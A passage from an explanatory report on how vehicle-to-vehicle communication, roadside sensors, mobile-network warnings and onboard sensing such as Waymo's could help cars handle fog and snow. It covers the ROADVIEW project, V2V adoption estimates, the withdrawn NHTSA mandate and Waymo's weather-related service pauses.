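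Several of ROADVIEW's other tools could also help a car with V2V. One estimates road grip, another estimates visibility, and the vehicle can adjust its route and speed to the weather. A sending car could use the visibility estimate in its object messages, and a receiving car could use the grip estimate to calculate how early it needs a warning. ROADVIEW gives no error rates for these functions in its announcement.

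ROADVIEW used V2I communication, with roadside sensors sending vehicles information about objects and weather. The project says this improves the vehicles' awareness of their surroundings, particularly when visibility is poor. This agrees with the experiments on roadside units, but the announcement doesn't give detection scores with and without the roadside data. The project's coordinator, Eren Aksoy, says it advanced automated driving from mainly fair weather "toward reliable performance" in bad weather, which describes a direction of progress rather than a measured level of safety.

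ROADVIEW also published the Snowy Scenes dataset, which contains more than 22,000 synchronised samples from several types of sensor, all recorded in real snow in Finland. It should help researchers train detectors and filters on better data than simulated snow.

### Production cars that transmit

Some ordinary cars already send V2V messages outside trials. Volkswagen made ITS-G5 (802.11p) radios standard in Europe with the eighth-generation Golf at the end of 2019, and later added them to its ID electric cars and other models. In China, several makers have sold models with LTE-V2X since about 2020. In the United States, General Motors sold a Cadillac sedan with an 802.11p radio from 2017 to 2019, but V2V did not spread to other mass-market models.

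Vehicle registers don't usually record whether a car has a V2V radio, so the next table gives rough estimates based on which models have carried the radios and for how long. The figures for Europe and China could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Region | Vehicles that transmit | Estimated number, late 2026 | Share of cars | Main messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Mostly Volkswagen Group cars | 2–4 million | 1–2% | Status messages and event warnings |
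| China | Selected models from several makers | 1–3 million | Under 1% | Status messages and event warnings |
| United States | Mostly public and commercial fleets, and test vehicles | Tens of thousands at most | About 0.01% | Status messages |

An event warning reports something that has happened to the sender or that its systems have detected, such as a crash, a breakdown or hard braking. In Europe these warnings have their own format, the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message. In fog, a warning can alert a driver to a broken-down Volkswagen Golf several hundred metres ahead.

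No carmaker appears to sell the public cars that send object messages. The large gains in the detection experiments depend on sharing objects, features or lidar data, so they are not yet available on the road. Today's messages cover other equipped cars and a limited set of events, and carmakers use them mainly to warn the driver.

If 2% of vehicles are equipped, the stopped van has a 2% chance of reporting its own position. If those vehicles also sent object messages, and five vehicles passed close enough to detect the van in fog, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one could report it. Some cars would need only software to send object messages, but others may lack the computing power or a suitable connection between the sensors and the radio.

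### The American mandate that never took effect

The first cars with V2V give their owners little benefit because few other cars can communicate with them. A carmaker that adds the radios early pays for equipment that becomes useful mainly once its competitors add it too. This was the main argument for making V2V compulsory.

In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, estimated the benefits of two V2V warnings, one for drivers about to enter an intersection when another vehicle is coming and one for drivers about to turn left across oncoming traffic. It calculated that if all vehicles had both, they could prevent between 25,000 and 592,000 crashes and save between 49 and 1,083 lives a year. News reports and supporters of V2V mostly repeated the upper figures.

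In December 2016, NHTSA proposed requiring all new cars and light trucks to broadcast status messages up to ten times a second, using 802.11p or a technology compatible with it. NHTSA expected carmakers to add warnings once the messages were available, but the proposal did not require any particular warning. The agency estimated that V2V would prevent roughly 400,000 to 600,000 crashes and 1,000 to 1,400 deaths a year, but only after three or four decades, when nearly all older cars had left the road.

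NHTSA's figures for how many crashes the warnings would prevent are weak evidence about fog or snow. They are based mainly on crashes at intersections, where the problem is usually that a building or another vehicle blocks the view. NHTSA multiplied the number of relevant crashes by an estimate of how often a warning would prevent one. That estimate came from tests and simulations because no large fleet of equipped vehicles existed. Wyoming's pilot project could not confirm or refute that estimate.

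Work on the proposal soon stalled. Carmakers disagreed about whether to use 802.11p or cellular radios, and in 2020 the FCC chose cellular, which meant vehicles would no longer be allowed to use the radio the proposal was based on. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023.

If the mandate had taken effect around 2020 and applied to all new cars a few years later, around a quarter or a third of American cars might have had radios by late 2026. The share would not have been higher because Americans keep their cars for a long time. That would be enough for cars to report most hazards on a busy motorway through object messages, even in fog, but the mandate covered only status messages.

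### Warnings through the mobile network

Cars can also exchange information through their maker's servers. Since 2016, for example, Volvo has used the mobile network to warn its drivers of slippery roads, first in Scandinavia and later across Europe. When one car detects low grip, the server warns others approaching the same place. It also warns them when a driver ahead switches on the hazard lights.

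This method needs no special radio and has no range limit, but it needs mobile coverage and adds delay. It is therefore better for warning about a stopped van far ahead than about sudden braking by the next car. Most of these services also connect only cars from one maker or from a group of makers that share data, so, like V2V, they are limited when few cars take part.

### Driverless taxis that rely on their own sensors

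Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tries to make each car capable of handling bad weather on its own. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) lists rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its cars already handle, but describes the cars as still being tested for snow.

The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, so one type of sensor can partly make up for another. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system clear water and ice from the sensors, whereas V2V can only work around the problem. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and the car reduces its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low grip.

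By October 2025, Waymo's cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That is a small part of the more than 100 million miles they had driven without a human driver. The snow mileage is enough for training and finding faults but not for measuring crash risk, because at the average crash rate on Interstate 80 a vehicle would have less than one crash in 100,000 miles. The article reporting the snow driving gives no crash rates or detection ranges for any weather.

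Unlike V2V, onboard sensing works from the first day, whether or not other vehicles have radios. It also detects pedestrians, animals and fallen trees near the car. It is easier to rely on in a city, where cars drive slowly. At 50 km/h, a car with a half-second reaction time needs about 32 metres to stop on a wet road, which is within some of the lidar ranges measured in fog. At 100 km/h, its stopping distance is beyond all of these ranges, so it would have to rely on radar.

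Waymo's cars use data from one another. In 2022 the company began building weather maps from its cars' sensor data. According to Waymo (2022), these maps can show drizzle that the National Weather Service's radar misses, and the company used them to run its services in San Francisco and Phoenix. The 2025 article describes each car as a "mobile weather station" that shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city.

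Waymo describes sharing information about the weather, not the positions of vehicles that one car has detected and another can't see. This resembles Wyoming's weather alerts more than V2V collision warnings. It can tell a car that a street ahead is foggy, and the car or the company can then choose a slower speed or another route. A single operator could share vehicle detections more easily than the whole car industry could, because its cars run compatible software and it can update them together. But a taxi fleet is only a small part of a city's traffic, so often no other Waymo car would be near the hazard.

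Waymo's service grew quickly in 2026. On 14 October it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). The cars get plenty of experience with heavy rain in these places, and with fog in San Francisco. None of these places gets much snow, so the expansion is not evidence that the cars can handle a northern winter.

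Waymo also stops its service when the weather is bad enough. On 18 November 2026 it halted rides in San Francisco, on the Peninsula and in the South Bay while a storm flooded streets, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Five days later it stopped again, this time before the storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) reports that the company cited official safety advice, exceptionally high tides and forecasts of severe storms. The city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so the pauses aren't evidence that the cars' sensors had failed.

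California had temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways the day before the first of these pauses. Three cars had driven into active roadworks on a freeway, and another had tried to pass patrol vehicles that were setting up a roadblock. Waymo said these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They had nothing to do with fog or snow, but the roadworks or patrol vehicles could have sent the cars a message that the lanes were closed, which is the kind of information that Wyoming sent to its trucks. A message would not have helped if the cars had already detected the closure and responded wrongly.
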